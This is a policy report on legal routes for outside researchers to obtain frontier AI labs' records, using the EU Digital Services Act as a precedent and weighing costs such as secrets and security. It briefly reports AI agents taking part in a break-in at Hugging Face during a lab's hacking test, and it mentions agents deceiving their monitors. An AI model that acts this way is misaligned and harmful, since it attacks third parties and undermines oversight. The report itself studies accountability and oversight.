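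Government can supply the information only if officials choose to seek it. President Biden's order of October 2023 used a Cold War statute, the Defense Production Act, to make developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety test results to the Commerce Department. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The FTC's commissioners decide what to ask companies, and in March 2025 Trump dismissed its two Democratic members. State attorneys general can investigate without federal help, and 15 Republican ones told OpenAI to preserve its records of the break-in, but each decides whether to go further.

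Government also has leverage as a customer. Ho, Martin and Tagal argue in *The Law of Evaluation* (2026) that existing public law supplies a mandate for serious evaluation of AI. Federal agencies must test high-impact AI systems in realistic conditions before using them and monitor them afterwards, and their purchase contracts must allow both. Private customers may have no such protection. An AI start-up offered a law school a licence that forbade any "test or review" of the product, and removed the restriction only after last-minute negotiations.

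These rules help an agency find out whether a system works for the agency's purposes. Their examples are systems that government buys or uses, so the rules don't cover a model that a lab keeps for its own research.

### Lawsuits

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath before trial, a process called discovery. A company that hides or destroys evidence risks severe penalties.

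Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 over its change from a non-profit into a business, and discovery in the case has revealed more sensitive information about a lab's leaders than any evaluator has reported. In January 2026 the court unsealed private notes from 2017 in which Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, had weighed turning the organisation into a company without Musk. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, testified that in 2023 he had written a 52-page memo for the company's independent directors about the conduct of the chief executive, Sam Altman, and that the board had discussed a merger with Anthropic after dismissing Altman.

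But Musk's lawyers asked about promises, money and control, because those were the issues in the case. The documents therefore contain a lot about OpenAI's history but very little that would help a researcher study its models. They also came out late. Brockman's notes were more than eight years old when they became public, and Sutskever's account of the memo took about two years to emerge.

Courts can also obtain more technical evidence. In November 2025 a judge in the newspapers' copyright case ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. A sociologist could study such a collection for years, but the court ordered it for the newspapers' lawyers and the experts they hired, under strict confidentiality. Those experts are not independent researchers, since one side pays them and the case determines what they look for.

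A researcher can't sue just to get data, because a court requires the plaintiff to have suffered an injury. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI, and its lawyers could then demand to know who decided to let the hacking test continue after the alert of 27 June. If the two companies settled first, the answer might stay private. Product liability, which David Sacks prefers to an approval regime, may make labs more careful, but it also brings out evidence only after somebody has been hurt and decided to sue.

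Tobacco is the best precedent for opening up an industry through the courts. Minnesota and other states sued the cigarette companies in the 1990s, obtained tens of millions of pages and, in the settlements of 1998, made the companies open them to the public. The University of California, San Francisco, still hosts the documents, and researchers have published hundreds of papers from them. Outsiders got almost everything, including what company scientists had known about addiction, but some of the memos were forty years old by the time they became public. Litigation like this would be too slow to help someone forecast what AI will do next year.

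### Filings for investors

A company that sells shares to the public must disclose facts that a reasonable investor would consider important, and shareholders can sue if its statements mislead them. Anthropic came under these rules in 2026. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), its 2 November filing reported quarterly revenue of $17 billion, an operating loss of $567 million and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

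The last figure is useful to people outside finance because a lab's computing power limits how large a model it can train and how many agents it can run. Forecasters can use it to learn something about Anthropic's plans that the company might not otherwise have published. The figure is also more reliable than a blog post because executives can be liable for errors in it.

Securities law protects investors, however, and the facts that matter to them can differ from those that matter to everyone else. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Damage of $1 billion, enough for an incident to count as a catastrophe under California's SB 53, would equal less than 0.06% of that value. Such an incident would probably still be material because of the lawsuits and loss of trust that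 would follow, but much smaller incidents might not be, and Anthropic makes the first judgement about which ones are.

Listed companies must also report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. OpenAI was not listed in July, so the rule did not apply to the Hugging Face break-in. Even if it had applied, it would not have required OpenAI to disclose logs or transcripts. An outsider who doubts a company's filing has no right to inspect the underlying records.

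### Whistleblowers

A company's staff know better than any senator or judge what to ask. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager, left Facebook with tens of thousands of pages of internal documents, which she gave to the Wall Street Journal, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission. They included Facebook research in which 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. She testified to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October, three weeks after the newspaper began reporting on the documents. Harvard University later opened an archive of them to researchers.

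Haugen showed outsiders more, and sooner, than any subpoena, regulator or lawsuit described here. The hearing was effective largely because senators could compare Facebook's public statements with her documents. But Haugen chose those documents, and only from the ones she could access. Facebook responded by restricting which employees could read some internal discussions of safety, so a later whistleblower would have had less to take.

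Staff at AI companies have given similar warnings, but without the documents. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* reports on an open letter that current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published in June 2024. The signatories wrote that labs had only weak obligations to share what they knew about risks with governments, and "none with civil society". They said that broad confidentiality agreements prevented staff from speaking, and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help because it protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks were not yet regulated. OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee that included board members, and that it had to protect its technology from hostile states.

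The confidentiality agreements were stricter than most people had realised. A month earlier, journalists had revealed that OpenAI could take back shares from departing employees who refused to sign a promise never to criticise it. OpenAI dropped the practice and released former staff from the promise. It is hard to know how much they would have said earlier if they had not been bound by it.

California's SB 53 has since filled part of the gap. It bars labs from punishing an employee who reports a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the lab has broken no other law. Large labs must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed about the response. The main protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who sees something alarming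 would have to rely on older laws.

The act also protects employees only when they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, not to a newspaper or a university. This limit is defensible, since an employee with a grievance could otherwise publish model weights or instructions for a weapon. As a result, independent researchers learn from these reports only what officials later release.

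Legal protection may not reassure staff either, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in the autumn. Staff still talk, however. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) says that Axios reported internal safety alarms at frontier labs in late November, and that leading Democrats called for new restrictions within days. But leaks are unpredictable, and silence from a lab's staff may mean that nothing is wrong or that they are afraid to speak.

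### Government testers

Government testers come closest to supplying the information without a new law, because they can examine a model before its release. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give federal staff access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, so they can check what the models can do and how dangerous they might be. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

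The government has shown that it can pressure labs. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. So the testers can probably get access to a model that a lab wants to sell, whatever the order calls the arrangement.

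Outsiders know little about how the White House's AI testing framework works. In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish it (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it (The Information, 2026, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the framework covers models that a lab uses internally and does not intend to release, like the one behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in.

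GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the same attack, belongs to a model family that the government had examined closely enough to ask for a limited release. Knowing whether government testers saw warning signs would help researchers judge how well pre-release tests predict what agents do later.

The federal testing centre, CAISSI, used to publish some of its findings. It has stopped, and Congress began asking why in August, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April its new director lost the job within days. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. In November the head of the centre's parent institute was also its acting director.

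In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Trump's science adviser and his national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some people think the move could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result, but outsiders have no published results to check.

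The White House has made separate demands of the labs. In October its new AI task force told them to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December the task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of September's accord, which *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) describes as nonbinding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January. The audits would come sooner than under any statute, since Illinois will not require them until 2028. But the companies will hire the auditors themselves, and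 as of November the administration had not said how it would check that labs were complying with the accord.

Some members of Congress want to make government testing compulsory. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft that Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest bill so far, would place government evaluators inside labs to test models before internal use as well as before release. Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect. Even then, researchers would see only the results that officials chose to publish.

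### What existing powers could replace

| Means | Can it compel a lab? | Do its users know what to ask? | How quick is it? | What do outside researchers see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional subpoena | Yes, if the majority wants to | With help from leaks, experts and earlier reports | Weeks if the lab cooperates, over a year if it fights | Whatever the committee publishes |
| FTC order | Yes | Yes, on subjects its staff have studied | About a year for the 2024 inquiry | A staff report |
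| Court discovery | Yes, for someone with a legal claim | Within the limits of the claim | Usually years | Unsealed documents and testimony |
| Securities filing | Yes, if the company is listed and the fact is material | The company decides what is material | Quarterly, or days for a material cyber incident | The whole filing |
| Whistleblower | No | Better than anyone outside | Immediate, or never | Whatever the person brings out |
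| Government tester | By pressure, through export controls | Yes, about the models it receives | Before release | Very little at present |

Existing powers could obtain more of the information a disclosure law would require than the law's supporters usually admit. The FTC could order annual reports from every large lab, and securities law already makes listed labs publish reliable spending figures. After a serious incident, a committee with a subpoena could do much of what the FRONTIER Act would ask a licensed assessor to do, and could question managers as well as examine models.

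They are much worse at finding a problem that nobody has reported. Congress asked about the summer's break-ins after the companies announced them, and The Next Web points out that no regulator had caught any of them. Anthropic found its own incidents only by searching old records. A senator can't subpoena the log of an incident that even the lab hasn't noticed, and an injured company can't sue until it knows who attacked it.

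None of these means would replace a right of access. A professor with a good idea about how AI agents deceive their monitors could send it to a committee, an agency or a plaintiff's lawyer and hope that one of them took it up, but would still need the lab's permission to test it on the lab's own records.

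## What happened when researchers gained a legal right to social media data?

Until 2023, academics who studied social media were in much the same position as academics who study AI labs today. Facebook, Twitter and their rivals held the data, decided who could see it and could later withdraw access. The European Union then gave researchers a right to some of that data in the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online platforms. This is the closest precedent for a right of access to AI labs because the same companies have now operated both with and without such a right, though the right to their non-public data is little more than a year old.

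### Access by goodwill

Facebook made its largest early promise of data access in 2018, after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained tens of millions of users' data through an academic's app. Facebook promised to give scholars privacy-protected data through a new academic body, Social Science One. More than a year and a half later, Facebook had released only a cut-down version of the first dataset, which covered web links that users had shared. Social Science One's *Public statement from the Co-Chairs and European Advisory Committee* said that Facebook had not provided "anything approaching adequate data access".

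The full dataset contained about 10 trillion cells, but it had a serious fault. In September 2021 Facebook announced that the American figures left out everyone whose political leanings it could not detect, about half of its American users. Researchers had by then used the data for two years, according to *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (Alba, 2021). Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino had found the fault by comparing the dataset with a report Facebook published on its most widely viewed posts.

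The error was apparently an accident, and it made Facebook look worse than it was. When Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their analysis with corrected data in an *Addendum to* their earlier research note, the share of clicks that went to fake news fell from 10% to 7%, though their main finding held. But Giglietto needed a second source to notice the missing data, and he had one only because Facebook chose to publish it.

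Researchers who collected their own data risked losing their accounts. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University built Ad Observer, a browser extension that let volunteers share the political ads Facebook showed them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Researchers, Knight Institute Call on Facebook to Reinstate Researchers' Accounts* (2021) recounts that Facebook told the researchers to stop two weeks before the 2020 election. Facebook disabled their accounts the following August, hours after Edelson told the company that she and McCoy were studying disinformation about the 6 January attack on the Capitol.

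Facebook said that the extension collected data about people who had not consented, and that the company had acted in line with its privacy programme under a Federal Trade Commission order. A commission official replied that the order allowed good-faith research. Three senators asked in a letter whether those people were simply the advertisers (U.S. Senate, 2021).

Companies also closed tools that many researchers relied on. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts that Twitter, now X, ended free access to its research API in 2023, and that Meta, Facebook's parent company, shut down CrowdTangle in 2024. Researchers and journalists had used CrowdTangle to track how public posts spread. Both companies could withdraw access without anyone's agreement.

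### The 2020 election studies

Voluntary cooperation did produce one project that outsiders could not have carried out alone. During the 2020 American election, Meta let a team of academics run experiments on consenting Facebook and Instagram users. Some users stayed off the platforms for six weeks, and others saw posts in chronological order instead of the algorithm's order. Princeton's school of public affairs reports that the team removed all reshared posts from the feeds of 23,000 people for three months (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

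The first four papers appeared in July 2023. One of them, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), reported that cutting the content users saw from like-minded sources by about a third had no measurable effect on their political attitudes. The other feed experiments gave similar results. The lead academics said in UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) that they did not know why. The changes might have been too brief, or people might have had too many other sources of information.

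Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project for three years as its independent rapporteur, attending more than 500 hours of meetings. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and not a model for the future in an interview published as *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023). The academics controlled the design of the studies and the interpretation of the results, but Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds and would not let them invent new features to test.

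The academics took no money from Meta, which paid the project's costs. Because they were not on its payroll, they could not handle raw data about individual users. They checked the code and watched Meta's researchers run it. For one paper they asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After a journal accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the company could have supplied network data. Wagner could not tell whether the refusal was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably volunteer nothing more.

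Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they expected to show the smallest effects. Experiments are also quicker to analyse than studies that combine several kinds of data, so there was an innocent reason for this order. But the early headlines suited Meta, and its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, made claims about the findings that Wagner thought went beyond the papers. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists six of the 17 planned papers as published by December 2024.

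A more serious problem emerged later, when researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst noticed that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's news feed in early November 2020 to push down untrustworthy sources, according to Courthouse News. For part of the study, the comparison group therefore saw fewer untrustworthy sources than the algorithm would normally have shown them. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* (Heiss and Freiling, 2026) reports that the researchers who ran the study accepted that this could have affected the results. Even excellent researchers with unusual access could misread an experiment because the company controlled the feed they were studying.

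### How Article 40 works

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes to data, but only from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under either route, the research must concern "systemic risks" to the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, children or fundamental rights.

Under Article 40(12), in force since 2023, researchers at universities and non-profit groups can ask for data that are already publicly visible, such as posts and view counts. They apply directly to the platform, which judges the application itself.

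Article 40(4) covers non-public data, such as how a recommendation system ranks posts or what users have reported to moderators. According to Agence Europe's *Qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025), the detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. Applicants must belong to a university or another non-profit body, inside or outside the EU, whose main purpose is research. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure and explain why they need it. *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a summary by the Croatian regulator HAKOM, adds that they must commit to publishing their results.

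The procedure has six steps:

1. The researcher applies through an online portal, either to the regulator at home or to the one in the country where the platform has its European base. The home regulator can only give an opinion. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (2025), decides for 15 of the 25 services that the rules covered when it surveyed researchers.
2. The deciding regulator has 80 working days to check whether the applicant meets the conditions.
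3. If so, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", a binding demand that specifies the data and the means of access, for example a secure computing environment.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so on only two grounds: it does not have the data, or access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, trade secrets in particular. It must also propose an alternative.
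5. The regulator rules on the objection within another 15 days. A mediator can try to settle any remaining dispute, and the parties can go to court.
6. The researcher studies the data and publishes the results. The regulator monitors compliance and, as Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* notes, can withdraw access at any time.

Meta was free to refuse the election team's request for network data. To refuse a request made under Article 40(4), it would have to give one of two reasons to an official who could overrule it.

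Researchers still have to work out what to ask for. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but the European Commission does not require these to be complete. It says researchers may request data that is not listed, but they have to guess what else exists, and *Puppets or partners?* (2026) points out that they may not know enough to describe the data they need. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* says applicants may first have to show that the platform's existing research API is not good enough, because the data must not be adequately available elsewhere.

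### Enforcement

The Commission enforces platforms' duties under both routes, but its enforcement so far has concerned public data. It opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024, partly because Meta planned to close CrowdTangle around the time of the European elections. Meta added live election dashboards to CrowdTangle, then shut the tool down that August. In October 2025 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to request public data.

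The European Commission issued the first fine under the DSA on 5 December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, describes three breaches, one of which concerned access for researchers. X's terms of service barred researchers from collecting public data independently, and its application process hindered those seeking access. The other two breaches concerned its blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements. European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* notes that X had 90 working days to fix the problems with data access.

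The Commission reached that decision almost two years after opening the case, and Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) called the fine lower than expected. It now makes up about 14% of all DSA fines. Scott's *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (2026) puts the total at €870 million, with the rest imposed on the Chinese shopping sites AliExpress and Temu. On 4 December 2026 the Commission began asking the public how well the DSA has worked.

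Researchers can also sue for access. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X to give the non-profit Democracy Reporting International public data for a study of that month's German election, and X challenged the order. Even if a platform eventually loses, delaying for a few weeks can defeat the purpose of the research.

### What applicants have received

For public data, results depend heavily on the platform. In March, LK Seiling and Sophia Graf of the DSA40 Collaboratory, a German project that tracks applications, reported that X had rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok had approved about three quarters (cited in Bruns, *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms*, 2026). Some platforms gave reasons for rejection that the DSA does not allow. The tracker relies on voluntary reports from researchers, so these proportions are approximate. *The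 Accountability Paradox* (2025) found approvals in about 34% of publicly documented cases from 2023 and 2024, but cautions that this sample is also incomplete.

Approval does not guarantee good data. *TikTok's Research API* (2025) found that the API returned no details for about one in eight videos that the researchers already knew existed. Democracy Reporting International's *Access Granted* objects to daily quotas and to terms that let a platform review findings before publication. Such a review resembles Anthropic's requirement that first-time evaluators submit their reports for approval, but the social media researchers had a legal right to the data.

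There is much less evidence about access to non-public data. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the rules took effect, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The Commission described them as under assessment, although Ireland had already rejected at least one. Nobody had obtained approval by 16 September, according to the latest report of outcomes, Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026), which covers a lecture given that day by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute.

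| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 2023 | October 2025 |
| Who may apply | Universities, non-profit groups | Researchers at non-profit research bodies |
| Who decides | The platform | A national regulator, usually Ireland's |
| Known results | X rejects about three in four; TikTok approves about three in four | 49 applications by May 2026, none approved by mid-September |
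| Penalties so far | Part of X's €120 million fine | None reported |

One rejected application explains some of the delay. Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi, who work at Dutch universities, applied with a colleague on the day the portal opened. They requested TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, including reported posts and TikTok's internal guidelines for moderators. The subject was plainly relevant, since the Commission was already investigating TikTok over risks to elections. Nearly four months later, they learned that their application had failed five of seven criteria (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026, *If at first you don't succeed*).

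Some of the failures were technical. The team could not prove that they were eligible researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of Ireland. Other failures were substantial, such as when the team gave too little justification for the data and periods they had requested. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and don't think the rules are pointless. They conclude that an application is a legal procedure, and that a researcher needs the university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start.

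Few researchers have that kind of help. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes a vicious circle in which scholars need data to win the grants that would pay for their data applications.

### Has the right produced new research?

The legal right to non-public data had produced no research by mid-September 2026, because no researchers had received any data. Platforms' voluntary cooperation, despite its faults, had produced the election experiments. Article 40 might never lead to similar experiments, because it entitles researchers to data but does not oblige platforms to change people's feeds.

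The right to public data has done more. TikTok opened its research API to Europeans in July 2023, probably because of the DSA, and researchers have used it to study the platform and to expose gaps in the data. According to *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), X now gives researchers free access only in cases the DSA covers and charges everyone else. Without the law, X would probably offer no free access, though most researchers who apply under the law don't get it.

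Companies have withdrawn much of the data access they offered voluntarily in 2020, so it would be unfair to compare the legal right only with the best of that access. In Britain, where researchers can't use Article 40 to study risks to their own country, Smart Data Research UK's *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (2026) found significant barriers this September. The procedure for non-public data is also new, and regulators published some of their guidance only after the first applications had arrived. The first approvals may come soon, but researchers have had a long wait for a first dataset, since the DSA became law four years ago, in 2022.

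### What would carry over to AI labs

The DSA's most useful feature to copy is the regulator between the researcher and the company. The researcher chooses the question, an official decides whether it justifies access, and the company can object but has no veto. None of the American AI laws or bills offers this. Vetting by a public body would also work for AI labs, and it would stop them from excluding qualified critics. But the regulator would need enough technical staff to judge the applications. Most of the DSA's work falls on one Irish authority, and a single office for AI labs could have a similar queue.

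Secure rooms would work for agent logs and incident records much as they do for social media data, but it matters who runs them. TikTok can watch everything non-academic researchers do in the virtual workspace it offers them, and its employees check the results of larger queries before releasing them. An AI lab with the same powers would learn what critics suspected before they finished their research.

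The DSA's threshold would not work for unreleased AI models because it depends on the number of European users, and an unreleased model has none. According to Bruns's September report, the Commission has now designated ChatGPT under the DSA as a search engine, so researchers may be able to request non-public data about its effects on, say, European elections. That data would not include the logs of the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

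A law for labs would also have to define "data". The DSA does not, and Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this by offering aggregated and anonymised figures. Article 40 also gives researchers no right to interview anyone. Outsiders who want to know why OpenAI let its hacking test continue would need to speak to staff, and Wagner's experience suggests that even cooperative employees may answer only what they are asked.

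A leaked social media dataset mainly exposes users, so the DSA's safeguards focus mostly on privacy. A lab's internal logs may contain little about customers, which would remove the privacy obstacle, but a thief who copied a model's weights would have the product itself. A lab could also plausibly claim that most interesting requests involve a trade secret. If a law for labs kept the DSA's second ground for objection, the regulator would have to rule on it in nearly every case.

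Social media researchers can check official data against posts they have collected themselves or that volunteers have donated. Nobody outside an AI lab can check its internal records this way. The best substitute so far is METR's cross-check at OpenAI, which needed two sets of records. A law that entitled researchers only to the data named in their application might give them only one set.

Far fewer people are able to study frontier labs' data than social media data. Social media research has a large academic community, yet researchers submitted only 49 applications for non-public data in almost seven months. Studying a frontier lab's logs requires knowledge of how agents and training systems work, and many people with that knowledge already work for a lab.

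They would also have less time. Eighty working days is about 16 weeks, and a lab's internal models are perhaps three to six months ahead of its public ones. If a researcher applied for records of an unreleased model on its first day of internal use, the lab could release the model before the regulator decided.

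## What could compulsory access cost, and can a law limit the cost?

If compulsory access were quick enough for researchers to inspect a model before its release, the lab would have less time to protect its secrets, which can be very valuable to rivals. Opponents also worry about theft, who the inspectors would be, and the expense. In the United States, they could raise several of these objections in court. A well-drafted law can at least partly address most of them, though some of the solutions would leave outsiders with less to publish.

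### Trade secrets

An evaluator inside a lab will read documents that a competitor would want, such as research plans, and will also pick up unwritten know-how, such as how the engineers make agents more reliable. Charnock and colleagues note that the evaluator may overhear some of it.

Other industries already let outsiders see valuable secrets. In American patent cases, one company's experts often have to read another company's source code. They read it on a secured computer at the offices of the owner's lawyers, who log every inspection, and they can't take the files away. Because people can't unlearn what they have read, the model order used by the federal court in northern California also bars those who have seen the code from helping to write patents in the same field until two years after the case.

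Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, who check that states do not divert nuclear material into weapons, go only to agreed points in a plant. The state can send someone with them and can reject an individual inspector. The European Central Bank's inspection teams work in a lockable room with read-only access to the bank's systems. In the United States, certain senior examiners must wait a year before they take paid work from a bank they supervised. This rule prevents favours more than leaks, because an examiner can still join a competing bank. A law for AI labs would also have to cover jobs at rival labs.

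With such a rule, evaluators could be less likely than the lab's own staff to carry secrets to a competitor. California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, so an engineer can leave one San Francisco lab and immediately join another.

These precedents protect secrets largely by keeping the findings private, which is a drawback for independent researchers. An American bank may not publish even the rating its examiners gave it, and courts often seal technical evidence in patent cases. Full access for one researcher is of little use to others if that researcher can't publish anything. If a law settles who may come in, people will argue instead about what those researchers may publish, as Anthropic, OpenAI and their evaluators were already doing in October.

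Labs may also overstate how much they need to hide, since some companies manage with far fewer secrets. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that IBM, its top scorer, disclosed six items that no other company did. But IBM does not compete to build the most capable model, so its training methods are worth less to a rival than OpenAI's.

### Security

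A leaked research plan mainly hurts the lab, but a stolen model could hurt anyone, because a thief who has the weights can remove the safeguards. A foreign intelligence service could also bribe anyone with access or steal their password.

Companies have already lost control of models through outsiders they trusted. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download its LLaMA model, and about a week later somebody posted the complete weights on BitTorrent. In April 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, unauthorised users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access given to a contractor, on the day the model's limited release began. Neither case involved evaluators working inside a lab. The LLaMA leak was possible because Meta handed out copies of the model, and a law on access need not require that.

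The British think tank RUSI consulted 39 experts on how to give outsiders access safely. Its report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), rates the dangers of each kind of access and proposes safeguards. The table lists the dangers it rates high.

| What the outsider can do | Dangers rated high | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model questions | Getting round its safety controls | Time limits, agreed rules for disclosing flaws |
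| Read its weights and internal activity | Theft, accidental exposure | Secure environments that data can't leave, logged sessions, staff screening |
| Change its weights or safety controls | Tampering, getting round safety controls, misuse, access that outlasts the project | Fine-tuning in isolation, credentials that expire automatically |
| See its training data | Copying the lab's methods, accidental exposure | Access only to what the study needs |
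| See test data and results | Accidental exposure | Security training, secure handling |

These ratings are expert opinions that Hurel and colleagues call indicative, some of the threats are hypothetical, and Google supported the project. The ordering is still plausible. It creates a problem for evaluators such as Apollo Research, who want to fine-tune models, because changing a model is the most dangerous kind of access in the framework. Evaluators could work on a separate copy to protect the version customers use, but a copy without safeguards would also be worth stealing.

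The framework has no separate category for agent logs, incident records or interviews with staff. Logs can contain passwords and details of a lab's systems, so somebody would have to screen them. But stealing them would not give a thief the model. Outsiders who want to judge a lab's conduct also need this material more than they need the weights.

Charnock and colleagues think evaluators who need sensitive access should usually work at the lab, on its computers, which is safer than sending them credentials over the internet. A few vetted visitors would add little to the risk from the lab's own staff. William Saunders told the Senate that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could once have stolen its best models. Hundreds of academics logging in from their universities would be harder to defend against, but a law could require their institutions to pass a security check first, like the one Hurel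 and colleagues propose for evaluators. This would favour large institutions, which can afford the security needed to pass.

### Who would do the inspecting?

Few organisations can evaluate a frontier lab. A law that suddenly required many evaluations would pull their staff away from research and could bring in firms that know how to complete a checklist but not how to find a hidden flaw.

New York City's experience shows how an audit law can fail. Since 2023, the city has required employers that use certain AI hiring tools to commission a bias audit and publish the results. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found that only 18 had published an audit. The law let each employer decide whether its tool was covered, so a missing audit did not prove a violation. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*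 (September 2026) also cites the law as apparently too narrow to change much.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the board Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect accounting firms. They also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's, and each finding to expire when the conditions behind it change. These rules would make box-ticking harder but would not increase the number of auditors, so a law would probably have to phase in its requirements.

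Critics also doubt the independence of existing evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think safety groups are too close to the top AI companies. Others object to evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded work on the dangers of AI. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR's spokesperson said he joined after the investigation had ended.

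These criticisms imply opposite biases. An evaluator who is too close to a lab might play down a danger, while one who has spent years worrying about catastrophe might exaggerate it. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors. That would help with the first bias, but in such a small field it would also exclude many of the people who understand the systems best.

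It would be better to let people who disagree examine the same evidence. The FRONTIER Act's licensed bodies could all end up hiring from the same small group, whereas a right open to any qualified researcher would also give access to sociologists, economists and people who think the risks are overblown.

### Burden and delay

Large labs can easily afford the fees. If an audit at Brundage and colleagues' second level of assurance costs $1 million a year, that would be 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold in California, New York and Massachusetts. An audit at the third level might cost $5 million, less than 0.01% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

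Revenue is a poor measure of how heavily an audit would burden a company that spends a lot before it sells much. The FRONTIER Act's middle tier starts at $50 million in revenue over three years, so a $1 million audit could take 6% of an average year's revenue. But a company in that tier has spent at least $1 billion on AI over those years, and the audit would add only 0.3% to an average year's spending. Start-ups that build products on other companies' models are far below all these thresholds.

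Staff time is more of a burden than the fees, because the engineers who can answer an evaluator's questions are also building the next model. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a liaison officer at each lab, and expect much of the preparation to resemble taking on a new employee. They also note that OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". If evaluators prevented one such incident, they could save a lab more time than they took up, though nobody knows how often they would prevent one.

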